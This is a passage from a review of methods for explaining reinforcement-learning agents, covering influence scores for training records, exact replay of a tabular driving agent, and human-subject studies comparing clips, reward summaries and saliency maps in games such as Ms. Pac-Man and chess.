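In a driving task, the records that did most to teach an agent to slow down behind another car changed during training. Early on, they came from all kinds of states and showed the agent either slowing down with a good result or doing something else with a bad one. In the middle of training, most of the top records came from states in which the agent was close behind another car. Once learning had almost finished, most influence scores were near zero and this pattern faded. A search for similar states would thus have found many of the influential records from the middle of training but missed many from the beginning.

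The most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In a small grid task, for example, the agent received credit for bad moves and blame for good ones. Hu and colleagues built a filter that removes harmful records before each update. Across several tasks, agents with the filter needed between 20 and 67 per cent fewer rounds to match the best result of standard training. Removing a similar number of random records made training worse, so the scores contain useful information. But they do not estimate what would have happened without a record, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning.

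### Effects over later rounds

A record can look harmful in its own round but prove useful later. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a spacecraft-landing task, some records that helped steady the craft had negative scores over one round but positive scores over several. Scoring only one round also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

RL-IF follows the small change that one record made to the weights through the later updates. The change alters how the network responds to later data, which Liu and colleagues call the optimisation effect, and it alters which data the agent collects, which they call the sampling effect. RL-IF comes much closer to Rege's intervention than a replay does, although it only approximates both effects.

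Liu and colleagues tested the scores by removing groups of records and training again with newly collected data. They used rank correlation to measure how well the scores predicted the order of the results, with 1 being a perfect prediction.

| Score | Ant (four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gradient score without later effects | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
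| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF beats the simpler score, but a correlation of 0.2 is too low for a developer to rely on RL-IF to show that a particular record caused a decision. Including the sampling effect made almost no difference, which is encouraging for methods that ignore it. However, the test covered only two rounds, so the agent had just one chance to collect different data. Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling effect becomes important.

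A filter based on RL-IF works in windows of up to five rounds. It trains the agent normally, removes the records with the worst scores, and trains again on the rest. In six tasks, it needed 25 to 55 per cent less data than standard PPO to reach the same performance. However, training twice takes time, and the filter was slower overall than standard PPO in two of the tasks.

Both groups also tested their filters on GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small language model from 2021, which they trained to produce less toxic text. Each record was a prompt with the model's complete response, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Hu and colleagues' filter removed about half of the records, and training with it outperformed standard training in less than half as many rounds, which cut the running time to about a quarter of that of standard training. Liu and colleagues report that training with their filter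 was more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as training with Hu and colleagues' filter.

These are gains in training, and neither experiment traced a particular response to the records that caused it. Rege lists three more methods for language models: one filters recent responses, one estimates influence from older recorded responses, and one measures how removing a training sample would change the final reward. By Rege's classification, none of them estimates the effect a single recorded event would have if all later data were collected again.

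### Replaying one road departure exactly

*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) studies an agent whose training can be replayed exactly. The agent stores its Q-values in a table with one entry for each state-action pair, and each update changes a single entry. Anyone with the initial table and the complete log can repeat the updates in order and get the same agent. They can also leave out one update and recalculate everything that followed.

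The agent drives a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. It receives seven rough measurements, such as its speed and the gap to the nearest object, and every 0.2 seconds it chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. Its final task is a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Irfan and colleagues call an update a bad experience if it involved a safety or task event, such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian.

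The log was replayed in three ways: with all its updates, without the bad experiences, and with the bad experiences but without their penalties. The table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal in each case.

| Training stage | Complete log | Without bad experiences | Without penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

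In the other three stages of training, the results differed by at most two drives. Keeping a bad experience without its penalty was often worse than removing it. The agent still received a reward for the progress it had made, so a dangerous action could look attractive. The drop to zero in the full task is harder to interpret because bad experiences made up 22 per cent of the updates in that stage, and the researchers didn't try removing the same number of ordinary ones.

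The evidence for single decisions is more precise. In one case, the agent steered left and braked as it approached a junction, and the question was why it didn't drive straight on and accelerate. In training episode 435, it had done that in the same state and left the road. The resulting update lowered the action's Q-value from 41.65 to 32.53. Leaving the road carries a penalty of 100 and ends the episode, so the target was about −100, and the update moved the value only 6 or 7 per cent of the way there. Under the agent's learning-rate rule, a step this small means the agent had already tried the action in that state roughly a hundred times.

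Replaying the log with and without this experience gives the following margins.

| Replay | Margin of "left and brake" over "straight and accelerate" | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 6.14 | left and brake |
| Without the penalty only | 0.48 | left and brake |
| Without the road departure | −1.49 | straight and accelerate |

The road departure shifted the margin by 7.63, of which the penalty accounts for 5.66. The other 1.97 comes from the ordinary reward for that step and from the end of the episode, which cut off all future reward. The agent would have braked even without the penalty, so the penalty isn't the only reason it brakes. Reward decomposition could show how much all the penalties together contributed to this choice, but it couldn't trace any of that contribution to episode 435.

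The shift of 7.63 is smaller than the immediate drop of 9.12 in the Q-value. The drop is the change from one update to the table, while the margins come from the end of training, after later updates.

Irfan and colleagues repeated the analysis for 47 decisions that came shortly before one of the altered agents failed. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the choice if the experiences or their penalties were removed. They found such a group every time, and in 46 of the 47 cases the agent then chose the same action as the agent that failed. A single experience was enough for 25 of the decisions.

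Removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the choice. This control provides limited evidence because most updates to a table don't affect distant entries. In a stricter test, removing ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed, so bad experiences were not always the only cause.

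Many of the decisions were also close. In the full task, the median gap between the two highest Q-values was only 0.009, and a small change in these values can reverse such a choice. For 5 of the 47 decisions, the agent had never tried its preferred action in that state during training.

To find out whether the decisions mattered for driving, Irfan and colleagues let an altered agent drive until just before its mistake and then gave control to the fully trained agent. The trained agent reached the goal in three of nine valid runs, while the agent without the experiences that explained its decision failed in all nine. In the six runs where the trained agent failed, it took over one to four steps before the car left the road, too late to recover. The trained agent rarely got into these situations by itself, and had passed through the state in question in only 38 of the 140 test cases behind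 the 47 decisions.

All of this is exact only for a table of Q-values and a fixed log. A new training run without episode 435 would have explored differently and collected different data. In a neural network, one update changes the Q-values of many states, so nobody can isolate its effect as neatly.

### Removal as a test of faithfulness

To test whether an experience influenced a decision, a developer can remove the experience, retrain the agent and check whether the decision changes. The developer could test retrieved clips this way before presenting them as causes. The comparison should include agents trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen experiences, with several random seeds for each group. Otherwise, a close decision may change by chance.

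Influence can find causes that a similarity search misses. In 15 of the 46 successful explanations in *D'BEAST*, the decisive experiences were in the state that the rejected action would have led to, rather than the state where the agent made its choice. A search for similar states might never return them. Influence can also reveal faults in the data, such as the false blood-pressure reading. Similar cases from rollouts are still needed, because they are usually a better guide to what will happen next.

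The table compares what the methods assume and how well their authors checked them.

| Method | What it removes | Later data | Check against actual removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | one transition | fixed | exact for their estimators |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | a cluster of trajectories | fixed | removes and retrains |
| Hiraoka and colleagues | 5,000 experiences | fixed | none; checks the direction of an effect |
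| Hu and colleagues | one record | one round only | retrains without all harmful records |
| Liu and colleagues | one record in one update | approximated | rank correlation of about 0.2 |
| Irfan and colleagues | a few bad experiences | fixed | exact for a table |

A similarity search needs only a recording and an embedding. Measuring influence requires much more, and the developer often has to plan for it before training. The masks of Hiraoka and colleagues must be in place from the start. An exact replay requires the initial table and the learning rate of every update as well as the transitions. RL-IF requires the data and intermediate weights from every round it covers, which PPO would normally discard, and it has to reprocess each later update to follow a change through it.

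The approximate methods are the only practical ones for large networks, but they have the weakest evidence behind them. Irfan and colleagues suggest using tabular agents as a reference, because a replay gives the correct answer for a fixed log. If an estimator can't find the road departure in episode 435, it would be hard to trust on a network where the correct answer is unknown.

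## What people learn from each kind of explanation

Hiding pixels or removing experiences can test whether an explanation is accurate, but not whether people can use it. Towers and colleagues showed 100 people explanations of Ms. Pac-Man agents and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Participants were right 53.0 per cent of the time with retrieved clips, 34.9 per cent with a summary of the agent's expected rewards, 28.7 per cent with a description of its next action and 22.5 per cent with a SARFA saliency map. Guessing would have given 25 per cent.

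The clips clearly did best at this task. But SARFA, which did worst, helped people considerably in a study with chess puzzles, so a ranking from one task may not hold for another.

### What the tasks measure

Suppose someone has seen an explanation of why the braking agent brakes at d = 8 and v = 5. A researcher can find out in several ways what the person got from it:

- A rating asks how clear or satisfying the explanation was, usually on a five-point scale. It measures the person's opinion.
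- Next-action prediction asks what the agent will do in another state, such as d = 8 and v = 3, where it also brakes. This measures whether the person has understood part of the policy.
- Goal identification asks which reward function the agent learned from. The options might be a penalty for collisions, a bonus for arriving early and a bonus for saving energy. This measures whether the person can tell what a series of actions is for.
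- Help with a task gives the person a job, such as deciding when to take over the brake pedal, and measures whether the explanation improves the result.

All but the rating have right and wrong answers. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) urge researchers to use such measures, because ratings measure only what people think of an explanation, not how well it works for a given problem. They think the same study can include both kinds of measure. Many researchers use neither. Only 14 of the 43 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents that Towers reviewed included a study with people.

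Objective tasks have weaknesses too. People can often predict an agent's next action from common sense, without any explanation. They can also identify its goal without knowing why it turned left at a particular junction. An explanation can improve people's performance without being faithful, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system that highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong.

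Earlier studies used simpler forms of goal identification. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) asked volunteers which of two objectives a Pac-Man agent had. Septon and colleagues asked which of two goals an agent put first, or whether it favoured neither. Towers reports that people in that study answered correctly about 60 per cent of the time with the best explanation, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

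### Four goals in one game

Towers and colleagues trained four DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own reward function:

- Eat Dots pays 1 point for every dot.
- Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts pays 1 point for every energy pill and every ghost. The pills turn the ghosts blue for a while, and only blue ghosts are edible.
- Survive pays half a point for every time step the agent stays alive.
- Lose a Life takes away half a point for every time step the agent stays alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

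The last goal makes no sense to a human player. The researchers included it because people who debug agents need to recognise irrational as well as rational behaviour.

The study used all four methods to explain each agent's decision in each of 20 game states, which made 320 questions. Each participant answered 16 questions, four per method, and every question received five answers. The clips came from a search for similar states. The reward summary used Temporal Reward Decomposition to chart the expected reward at each of the next 40 steps, and the language model GPT-4o described the chart in a sentence. A single line of text describing the next action served as a baseline.

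The table shows the number of correct answers, out of about 100 for each combination.

| Agent's goal | Clips | Reward summary | Next action | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat Dots | 41 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | 69 | 31 | 18 | 21 |
| Survive | 58 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Lose a Life | 45 | 51 | 26 | 16 |

People who watched the clips identified each of the four goals more often than they would have by guessing, but they confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that eats energy pills and ghosts 46 times, more often than they identified it correctly. This is understandable, since an agent that clears the maze of dots will also reach the pills. They also mistook the Lose a Life agent for the one that eats pills and ghosts 28 times, perhaps because running at ghosts to die looks much like running at them to eat them. One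 participant wrote of the clips, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?"

The reward summary came second because of a single goal, Lose a Life. It is the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the sign alone. For the other three agents, excluding the few answers that chose Lose a Life, participants were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three goals. The most common error was mistaking Survive for Eat Dots. These two goals give similar rewards, since the dot-eating agent gets a point every two or three steps.

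With the next-action description, participants favoured the answer "Survive" whatever the agent was doing. They chose it 46 times when it was correct and almost as often (41 times) for the dot-eating agent, so the correct answers are weak evidence that the description helped. The researchers suspect that people would rather believe an agent wants to survive or eat dots than that it wants to die.

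For every goal, the most popular answer with SARFA was wrong. Towers and colleagues think that people misread the maps consistently, because the features that matter to the network for a goal are not the ones a person would expect. The evidence for this is thin, because even if everyone had guessed, there would have been about a one in three chance of the most popular answer being wrong for all four goals. The clearest sign of misreading is in the answers for Lose a Life, where 37 chose Eat Dots and only 16 were right.

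Guessing would usually get between 21 and 29 per cent of 400 answers right. Participants did not score clearly better or worse than that with either SARFA or the next-action description. Five participants got at least three of their four questions right with SARFA, about as many as guessing would produce, compared with 44 with the clips.

### Retrieving a clip or watching the agent

The results don't establish that similar past cases are the best way to explain a decision, because the clips of those cases were the only explanations that showed the agent playing the game. No participants saw a random clip of the same agent, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing a similar case from the benefit of watching the agent play at all.

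Similarity may not matter much for this question, because an agent has the same goal in every state. If the state to explain is an empty corridor, a random clip in which the agent eats an energy pill and chases a ghost could reveal more about its goal than a clip of a similar corridor. Asking people to predict the agent's next action would be a better test of retrieval. A random clip of the braking agent might show it coasting along an empty road, which would not help people predict what it does near an obstacle.

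A follow-up experiment could fill this gap by adding two groups, one shown random clips from the same agent and one shown random clips that begin with the same action. If the retrieved clips helped people more than either kind of random clip, the similarity search would explain the benefit. The researchers would also need to state whether the clips came from training or from rollouts of the finished agents, because clips from early training would show clumsy play and make the goals harder to recognise.

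The task also put explanations of the next action at a disadvantage. In nine of the 20 states, agents with different goals had the same best action, so even an accurate description of that action could not distinguish them. A saliency map for a single action has much the same problem. SARFA's score is therefore evidence that its maps are a poor guide to an agent's goal, but not that they highlight the wrong pixels.

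The result for the reward summary also can't be taken as a result for Q-value plots, because those plots don't show when the rewards arrive. Among these four agents, Lose a Life would have been identifiable from its negative totals, but the other three would probably have been harder to tell apart than with the summary. The summary's score may also partly reflect how it was presented. Several participants couldn't read the chart, and one said they would need more mathematics to feel confident about identifying a goal from it.

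### Confidence and accuracy

Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale after every answer. The table groups the two lowest and the two highest levels. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 38 (37) | 49 (92) | 57 (271) |
| Reward summary | 35 (88) | 33 (132) | 37 (180) |
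| Next action | 33 (51) | 29 (129) | 28 (220) |
| SARFA | 18 (97) | 25 (115) | 24 (188) |

People were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and only 38 per cent of those were right. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the clips. With the next-action description, people were very confident in 48 answers, and 21 per cent of those were right. According to the paper's text, accuracy with this description fell at each higher level of confidence, but in the paper's table it is about 29 per cent at each of the three middle levels.

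Participants' average confidence only weakly predicted their average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.16.

Participants also rated each kind of explanation as a whole on how well it helped them understand the agent's goal. They were right nearly twice as often with the clips as with the next-action description, but gave the two similar average ratings, 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5. The reward summary had the lowest rating, 3.01, but the second-highest accuracy.

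In Towers's thesis, the 32 people who reported understanding little or nothing from the reward summary identified 42 per cent of the goals, while the 40 who felt they had mostly or completely understood it identified 32 per cent. The gap could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that people who rated their understanding higher were better able to use the charts. Participants with AI experience also did no better, averaging 33.0 per cent over all the questions, compared with 36.2 per cent for those without it.

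Two features of the survey may have made overconfidence worse. Participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not correct a mistaken way of reading a map or chart. Their accuracy was 31.7 per cent on the first question and 30.7 per cent on the last, while their average time per question fell from more than 30 seconds to about 15. The survey also had no attention checks after its opening questions, so some people may have clicked through without paying attention. A developer debugging an agent can test a guess by running the agent again, and might become better calibrated with practice.

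Other studies have also found that explanations that help people perform better do not necessarily get higher ratings. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested images that show how a game frame would have to change for the agent to act differently. Participants had to work out what mattered to three Pac-Man agents. According to Towers, average scores in the three groups ranged from 0.8 to 1.65 out of 3, but satisfaction did not differ significantly. Towers also describes a study by Madumal and colleagues in which 120 people predicted the actions of an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants predicted best with a causal explanation, but their ratings of confidence and reliability were no higher than with the other explanations.

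### Ratings from 26 students

Towers had already compared clips with saliency maps in a study that collected only ratings. Twenty-six student volunteers saw explanations of agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, and rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale. Retrieved clips averaged 3.5, while the two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, each averaged 2.5.

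Clips of a whole skill with a caption describing the skill had the highest average, 4.0. The same kind of clip without a caption averaged 3.3, so people seem to like having someone interpret the behaviour for them. However, a person has to write the captions, and the study did not check whether they helped anyone understand the agent better. One of the four statements was "Using the explanation, I can predict the agent's next action", but the students never had to make a prediction.

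The students also chose between pairs of explanations. For understanding the agent, 67 per cent preferred the clips to Grad-CAM and 17 per cent preferred Grad-CAM. Every preference figure in the study is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that only about six of the 26 students judged each pair, so 67 against 17 per cent may mean four people against one. One sentence in the thesis puts Grad-CAM ahead of the clips by 63 to 17 per cent, but this contradicts the thesis's grid of results, in which the clips lead on all four statements.

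The students rated the saliency maps slightly lower for Seaquest, which few of them knew, than for the other two games. Towers suggests that people need to know a game before they can make sense of a saliency map. This is plausible, but the saliency ratings dropped by only 0.2 to 0.25 points, compared with 0.15 for the retrieved clips, and with 26 people that difference is too small to support the idea.

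### Important moments and random ones

In an older experiment, Huber, Weitz and colleagues did include random clips of the same agent, though they chose the other clips by importance rather than similarity. For *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), they trained three Pac-Man agents: one learned from the normal score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

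The researchers recorded 10,000 steps of play from each agent and made two kinds of short video summary. One kind showed five moments picked at random. For the other, an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose moments with a large Q-value margin between the best action and the second best, skipping any that resembled moments it had already chosen. The algorithm used the Q-values only to find decisions with a lot at stake, and viewers never saw them. Half of the groups also saw LRP saliency maps laid over the video.

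The 133 participants had two main tasks. In the first, they named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. In the second, they chose which agent in each pair they would want to play on their behalf, and earned a bonus for picking the one that scored more. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time in the second task.

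| Summary | Points for important objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with saliency | 2.55 | 71% |

People who saw important moments did significantly better than people who saw other moments, in both tasks without saliency maps but only in the first task with them. This suggests that some clips of an agent are much more informative than others for identifying its goal. The most similar clip may not be one of the informative ones, since a state can closely resemble the present one even when the agent's choice of action hardly matters there.

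Adding saliency maps produced no significant improvement in either task. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers, which may be part of the reason. The maps did seem to help people notice that the agents responded mainly to what was near Pac-Man. Among the 17 participants with advanced AI experience whose answers counted in the second task, those who had seen saliency maps chose the better agent more often. Huber and colleagues did not test this further because each group had only four or five of these participants.

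### Q-values as maps and numbers

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* contains the closest test of a Q-value map, in which some participants saw the average Q-values of two paths. The paper's own method trains an additional network for each source of reward to learn how strongly that source affects each state. A template turns a comparison of two paths into a sentence, for example that the agent went up because the way down passes through "regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles".

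In the first experiment, 81 people watched an agent cross a small grid that contained a goal and several coloured shapes, some of them harmful. They then predicted its route in two further episodes. The table shows how many predicted both routes correctly.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Sentence about sources of reward | 18 of 21 |
| Average Q-value of each path | 14 of 21 |
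| Heat map of the highest Q-value at each position | 12 of 19 |
| None | 11 of 20 |

Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was statistically significant. The heat map and the Q-values may have helped a little, but the groups were too small to tell. Seven of the 19 people who saw the heat map did not find it useful. Like other maps of the highest Q-value, it didn't show which action the agent preferred.

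The second experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that Minecraft players would have no advantage. Three groups of 32 people predicted one of the agent's decisions and then predicted what it would do next. Between the two predictions, two of the groups received an explanation of the first decision. The number of correct predictions rose from 13 to 23 in the group that read about sources of reward, stayed at 9 in the group that read the two Q-values, and fell from 12 to 11 in the group that received no explanation.

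This comparison put the Q-values at a disadvantage. A typical Q-value explanation gave a value of 6.99 for getting wood from one forest and 5.59 for getting it from another. These values agree with the choice the agent had just made but contain no information about the next one. The competing sentences listed the agent's next priorities, so they nearly gave the answer. In a fairer test, people would choose between the same two forests under slightly different conditions.

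Neither experiment included retrieved clips or a contour plot of the margin between two actions. For the braking agent, such a plot would probably help people predict the next action better than any clip would, because its zero-margin line shows which action the agent chooses at every distance and speed, while a clip shows the choice only for the states it passes through.

### Reward bars in a strategy game

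In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested Q-values split by source of reward. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four areas of a map, and recruited 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. One group saw only the game. The other groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. The bars showed the Q-value of each attack divided into six parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

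Participants predicted each of 14 attacks before they saw what the agent did and why. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both the bars and the saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. Taken separately, the bars had a clear effect, and the saliency maps had a weaker one that was not quite significant.

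Each explanation drew attention to different things. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming friendly forts even when it was about to attack an enemy. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the training method, SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent follows while exploring. During training, the agent's random moves sometimes led it to attack its friends, and its Q-values still included those losses after the random moves had stopped. A saliency map could hardly have exposed this fault. However, 10 of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen the saliency maps.

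The explanations did not make people reliably better at predicting attacks. When the agent's choice was counterintuitive, every group did no better than guessing. At three decision points, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with neither had the highest. One person who had seen neither reasoned correctly that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some people with both tried to take every bar and map into account. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

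The same explanations therefore improved people's descriptions of the agent but not their predictions. This may be partly because participants saw an explanation only after each decision, so they had to work out for themselves how it applied to a new map.

### Saliency maps as hints

In an earlier study of Pac-Man, Iyer and colleagues found that people could match the team's object saliency maps to the right game situations. But when people had to predict what the agent would do, plain screenshots helped as much as the maps.

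A study with chess players had a very different result. Puri and colleagues, who developed SARFA, gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players. Some puzzles came with a saliency map that highlighted pieces important to a chess program's move, and others had no map. Towers reports these results:

| Saliency map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
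| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

SARFA made players faster and more accurate, but they did much worse with the other map than with no map. This is probably because the other map, unlike SARFA, also marks pieces that have no part in the tactic. Players who trusted it would have spent their time on the wrong pieces. A study that compared the two maps only with each other would not have shown this harm.

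The chess puzzles also suited saliency maps better than the question about Ms. Pac-Man goals did. A puzzle's solution depends on pieces already on the board, which a map can highlight, whereas a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal becomes visible only in what it does over many steps. But solving more puzzles with the maps doesn't show that players understood the program. A map that marked the best move would probably have helped them even more, without revealing anything about how the program found it.
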